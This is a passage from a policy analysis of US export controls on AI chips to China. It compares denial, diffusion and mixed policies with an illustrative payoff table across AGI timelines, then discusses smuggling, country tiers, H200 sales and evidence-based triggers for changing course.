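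Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment rather than chips, the United States would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on sales and servicing, and would extend its own controls if they refused. Restrictions on new machines would matter mostly from about 2032, but servicing restrictions could have an effect sooner because they apply to machines that Chinese factories already have. The act could seriously damage diplomatic relations, since the United States would be threatening the allies whose cooperation the equipment controls depend on.

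The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, but congressional negotiators left it out of the defence act in December 2025. The January 2026 rule included a similar condition, that exports must not delay American orders, though the Commerce Department can remove that condition at any time.

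## Does a mixed policy beat both pure ones?

A mixed policy beats both denial and diffusion under a wide range of timelines if it keeps American chips from Chinese developers and still lets friendly countries buy them. If chips leak to China and friendly countries feel shut out, one of the pure policies is better, however soon AGI arrives. Adjusting the policy as evidence comes in helps less than it seems to, because Washington has sometimes taken years to close gaps it knew about.

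### Adding a mix to the payoff table

In the table's sound mix, the United States denies chips to China, sells them to most other countries and checks where they end up. The leaky mix has similar rules on paper, but they work badly. As before, the payoffs are illustrative.

| Policy | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 6 | 8 | −4 | 9 | −4 |
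| Diffusion | −6 | −2 | 5 | 12 | −6 |
| Sound mix | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaky mix | −1 | 1 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Coin toss between denial and diffusion (average) | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

The sound mix doesn't dominate either pure policy. Denial beats it by two points in the first two windows, and diffusion beats it by three in the late one. But the mix is never more than three points behind the best policy, so its maximum regret is much lower than either pure policy's.

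It also does well on expected value. Let q again be the probability that AGI arrives after 2035, with the rest split equally between the early and middle windows. The sound mix is then worth

5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q.

The mix scores higher than denial (7 − 11q) if q is above 0.25, and higher than diffusion (−4 + 9q) if q is below 0.75. Under medium timelines, the mix beats denial, 3.9 to 2.7. Denial beats the mix under short timelines, 5.4 to 4.2, and the mix and diffusion are practically tied at about 2.8 under long ones.

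A mix can beat the average of denial and diffusion because each of those policies combines a decision about China with a decision about other countries. Compared with denial, the sound mix adds sales to third countries, which change the three payoffs by −2, −2 and +6. Full diffusion also adds sales to China, which change them by a further −10, −8 and +3. In the table, third countries therefore account for two-thirds of diffusion's late benefit but only about a fifth of its earlier harm. The estimate of the benefit is reasonable, since Beijing lets in so few American chips that most lasting influence would have to come from elsewhere, but the estimate of the harm is much less secure.

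### How mixing fails

Under a leaky mixed policy, enough chips reach China to cancel most of the benefit of denial. Buyers in friendly countries still face paperwork and delays, so some look for other suppliers. China also builds up its own chip industry as if the United States had cut it off completely.

The leaky mix is worse in every window than tossing a coin between denial and diffusion, though it isn't the worst policy in any window. Whatever the probabilities, the better of the two pure policies is worth at least as much as the coin toss, so no belief about timelines makes the leaky mix the best choice. Even at q = 0.55, where the better pure policy is worth least, denial and diffusion are each worth 0.95 and the leaky mix is worth −0.55.

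The cautious decision rules discussed earlier don't reveal this problem. The leaky mix has a better worst payoff and a smaller maximum regret than either pure policy, so an official following either rule would choose it over both. The official would reject it only if the coin toss were also an option. No government would set chip policy by tossing a coin, but officials should be suspicious of a compromise whose only merit is that it is never the worst choice.

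Officials also have to choose a mix before they know whether it will be leaky or sound. Under medium timelines, a leaky mix is worth −0.3, a sound one 3.9, and denial 2.7, so mixing beats denial in expectation only if the chance of a sound mix is above 71%. At q = 0.55, that threshold is 39%.

### What makes a mix sound

A mixed policy works only if the US can sell chips to allies without also supplying China. Under medium timelines, the mix beats denial as long as the loss from third-country sales is less than 4 points in each of the first two windows. The table assumes a loss of 2 points. Since smuggled and rented chips recently made up almost half of China's AI compute, the loss under American policy before November 2026 may well have exceeded the 4-point limit.

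Separation also depends on how Washington treats its allies. The Carnegie Endowment warns that if the United States restricted chip sales to close partners, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to cooperate on further equipment controls or even drop existing ones. Generous chip sales to those countries therefore help keep chipmaking machines out of China, which is one reason a mixed policy could work better than denying chips to nearly everyone.

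Partial denial could also provoke as strong a Chinese response as full denial. So far it seems to have done so in chipmaking, where Beijing kept protecting domestic companies even when Washington offered H200s. Retaliation seems to depend more on circumstances, since China extended its mineral concessions about a week after the November rule. A mixed policy may therefore reduce the risk of a sudden mineral embargo, but it probably won't slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

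Enforcement has to cover American buyers as well as foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, though this is hard to check. If they are right, even a perfect system of foreign tiers would miss that source.

### Selling older chips to China

If selling China older chips, such as the H200, as a compromise brings a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the benefit of full sales, it is worthwhile only for someone who would also favour full sales. In the table, adding a tenth of full sales to China changes the sound mix's payoffs by −1, −0.8 and +0.3. The expected change is positive only if q is above 0.75, the same threshold above which full diffusion beats the mix.

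A limited sale is therefore a useful hedge only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. Supporters can argue that it does. Programmers write for the same CUDA platform on an H200 as on Nvidia's newest chip, so selling the older chip might preserve most of the lock-in while giving China less computing power.

This argument has two problems. First, buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that early American controls underestimated this inefficient but effective workaround. The controls also relied too heavily on limiting the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust later. Second, Huawei expects to release a chip roughly as fast as the H200 in early 2027. Once Chinese developers can buy enough of those, the H200 will no longer do much to keep them on CUDA.

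The actual sales were too brief to settle the matter, but they show that a mixed policy that depends on a company's willingness to sell can end without any change in the rules. In July 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler had told Congress only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia then made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter and stopped. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) notes that the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. The committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that national security was making "major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

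The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also criticises the H200 policy for creating ambiguity and making enforcement harder. The criticism is fair, because an inspector who finds an Nvidia data-centre chip in China has to check its model, owner and licence if some chips are legal, but not if all of them are banned.

### Tiering by country

Sorting countries into tiers is a more promising mix, because it puts the restrictions on the buyers who cause most of the harm. But smugglers respond by moving to other countries. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2025 that smuggling appeared in South-East Asia after Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China. It expected new controls in South-East Asia to push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months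 later, the November rule covered four South-East Asian countries and Brazil.

The Carnegie Endowment still prefers tiers to the alternatives, because negotiating separately with dozens of governments would overwhelm the officials responsible. It would put the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier, give India a larger quota and make clear that other countries can move up. It would also cut the number of chips that a company in the middle tier can buy without a licence from about 1,700 a year to about 300, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy the full allowance through each. The limit would double each year for three years, which is slower than the growth in the world's computing power.

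These changes are sensible because they would loosen restrictions on countries where diversion is unlikely and tighten them on the small orders that smugglers can exploit. But they would do nothing about chips re-exported from the United States.

The main long-term danger is that countries in the middle tier lose interest in American technology. CSIS expects them to drift away slowly rather than rebel openly, building modest AI systems of their own to become less dependent on Washington. It also argued that the AI Diffusion Rule encouraged them to use open models, because its controls on model weights didn't apply to those. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so a tier system meant to spread American AI could lead these countries to adopt Chinese models instead.

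A lower tier can also push a government to improve its own enforcement. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reports that, a few days before the Commerce Department published the November rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. If Malaysia passes and enforces the law, Washington should move it up a tier, or other countries will have little reason to follow Malaysia's example.

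### The worst of both worlds

In April 2026, Chatham House argued that inconsistent American policy had produced "the worst of both worlds", because President Trump was relaxing chip controls while Congress pushed to tighten them through the Chip Security Act.

The charge fairly describes what partners face, but it is a better argument against changing policy often than against mixing. A stable mix sets different rules for different buyers but rarely changes any one buyer's rules, whereas an alternating policy changes them from one year to the next. The Chip Security Act is compatible with selling chips abroad, since checking where chips are would make those sales safer.

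Alternating between denial and open sales is likely to be worse than the average of the two policies. Suppose Washington switches every two years. Chinese developers who expect the next ban will buy extra chips while they can, so they may get well over half the chips that permanent sales would have given them. American companies, meanwhile, never get the five or so uninterrupted years they need to build lasting influence, so the United States gets little of the later benefit of diffusion.

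Actual policy has changed faster than that. The ban on H20 sales lasted three months, and Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China less than a year after Trump announced that it could. Some of these reversals were reasonable responses to events, but a Chinese customer would learn from them to buy quickly and not rely on continued supply from the US.

Chatham House would replace reliance on chip controls with several layers: limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who can query powerful models and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. Allies would adopt the same rules. This is also a mixed policy, and evading all the layers would be harder than evading one. But it would need even more cooperation between governments than chip controls do, and restrictions on American models wouldn't affect Chinese ones.

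### Changing course as evidence arrives

Sullivan and Feldman say officials should hedge against the most dangerous worlds and work out which policies they could reverse if their base case, the world they consider most likely, turned out to be wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and want the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, to test current policy against all of them.

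An official who expects AI progress to level off might favour selling H200s to China, but this procedure would also require them to consider what effect those chips would have if superintelligence were close. Large sales to China fail that test because Washington can't recall the chips, while sales to Japan pass easily. The procedure therefore tends to lead to something like the sound mix, though it doesn't settle how much risk officials should accept.

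Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing policy and its assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both could happen soon. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, and METR's estimate for the best public models is up to 27 hours. AI would reach 80 hours in spring 2027 if this figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR has recently measured, or in autumn 2027 if it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier.

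Officials could still argue for months about whether either trigger had been met. METR's figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, and OpenAI's 46% success rate was on research tasks that take only a few hours. Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

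They also recommend basing security measures on the shorter plausible timelines but keeping support for research and infrastructure steady, because stopping and starting is costly. They don't apply this approach to chip exports. If we do, the result is again close to the sound mix, with strict rules for China and steady sales to allies.

### Triggers for chip policy

The following triggers would be specific enough to use. The numbers are only suggestions.

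| Observable event | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find at two or more companies that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Cut off large rentals to Chinese companies and stop licensing chips for them | Too late to affect training if AGI is a year away |
| Auditors can't locate 5% of the chips exported to a country | Require licences for that country | Smugglers move to another country |
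| Beijing lifts its limits on imports of American chips | Pause licences for China and review them | Buyers may already have stocked up |
| Chinese factories meet 80% of the country's demand for AI compute | Consider chip sales, but keep equipment controls | China could exaggerate its output |
| AI barely improves at open-ended work for two years | Consider larger sales to China | Progress could resume |

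Delay is the most serious problem for triggers that tighten controls. The bureau revised its October 2022 controls about a year after introducing them, according to CNAS (2023), a security think tank. Restricting chip rentals took longer. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, which discusses the 2023 revision, described how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia A100s through cloud providers, but the Commerce Department didn't restrict such rentals until November 2026.

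If writing a rule takes a year and denied chips take another year and a half to affect Chinese models, the trigger has to come at least two and a half years before AGI. If the rule took three years, as with rentals, the trigger would have to come at least four and a half years before. Washington can act much faster when it already has the legal power, as it did with the H20. A ready-made plan like the one Sullivan and Feldman want could remove most of the delay in writing a rule, but it couldn't shorten the time that denied chips take to affect models.

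Waiting to loosen controls does less harm than waiting to tighten them, because the main benefits of diffusion take five years or more to build. So it makes sense to start with strict limits on sales to China and relax them if the evidence suggests AGI is far off. Triggers for tightening controls are most useful for chip rentals, which a provider can end almost immediately.

Lobbying is harder to plan for. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. That doesn't prove a company influenced him, but it shows how much case-by-case review depends on the people in charge. An automatic trigger would protect individual decisions from such pressure, though companies would then lobby over its definition. Much of the evidence also comes from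 companies with a stake in the policy, since Nvidia knows the most about Chinese demand for its chips and developers like Anthropic know the most about AI progress.

A default that officials can override is a reasonable compromise between an automatic response and full discretion. If a trigger were met, licences for China would lapse after 60 days unless the government renewed them and published its reasons. Officials could still correct a false alarm, but if they ignored a real one, the licences would lapse.

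China would also anticipate the triggers. If Chinese companies expected licences to end once AI reached a published threshold, they would order as many chips as possible just before it did. A quarterly limit on deliveries would prevent most of this stockpiling. China could also try to influence the measurements, for example by overstating its chip production to persuade Washington that denial was pointless.

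Black-market prices are harder to fake than production announcements, but they are ambiguous. If Nvidia chips stopped being much more expensive in China than elsewhere, the reason might be that Chinese factories had caught up or that smugglers had found a better route. Denial would be achieving less in both cases, but the right response to better smuggling is stronger enforcement, not open sales. Officials would need to check prices against independent estimates of Chinese production before loosening export controls.
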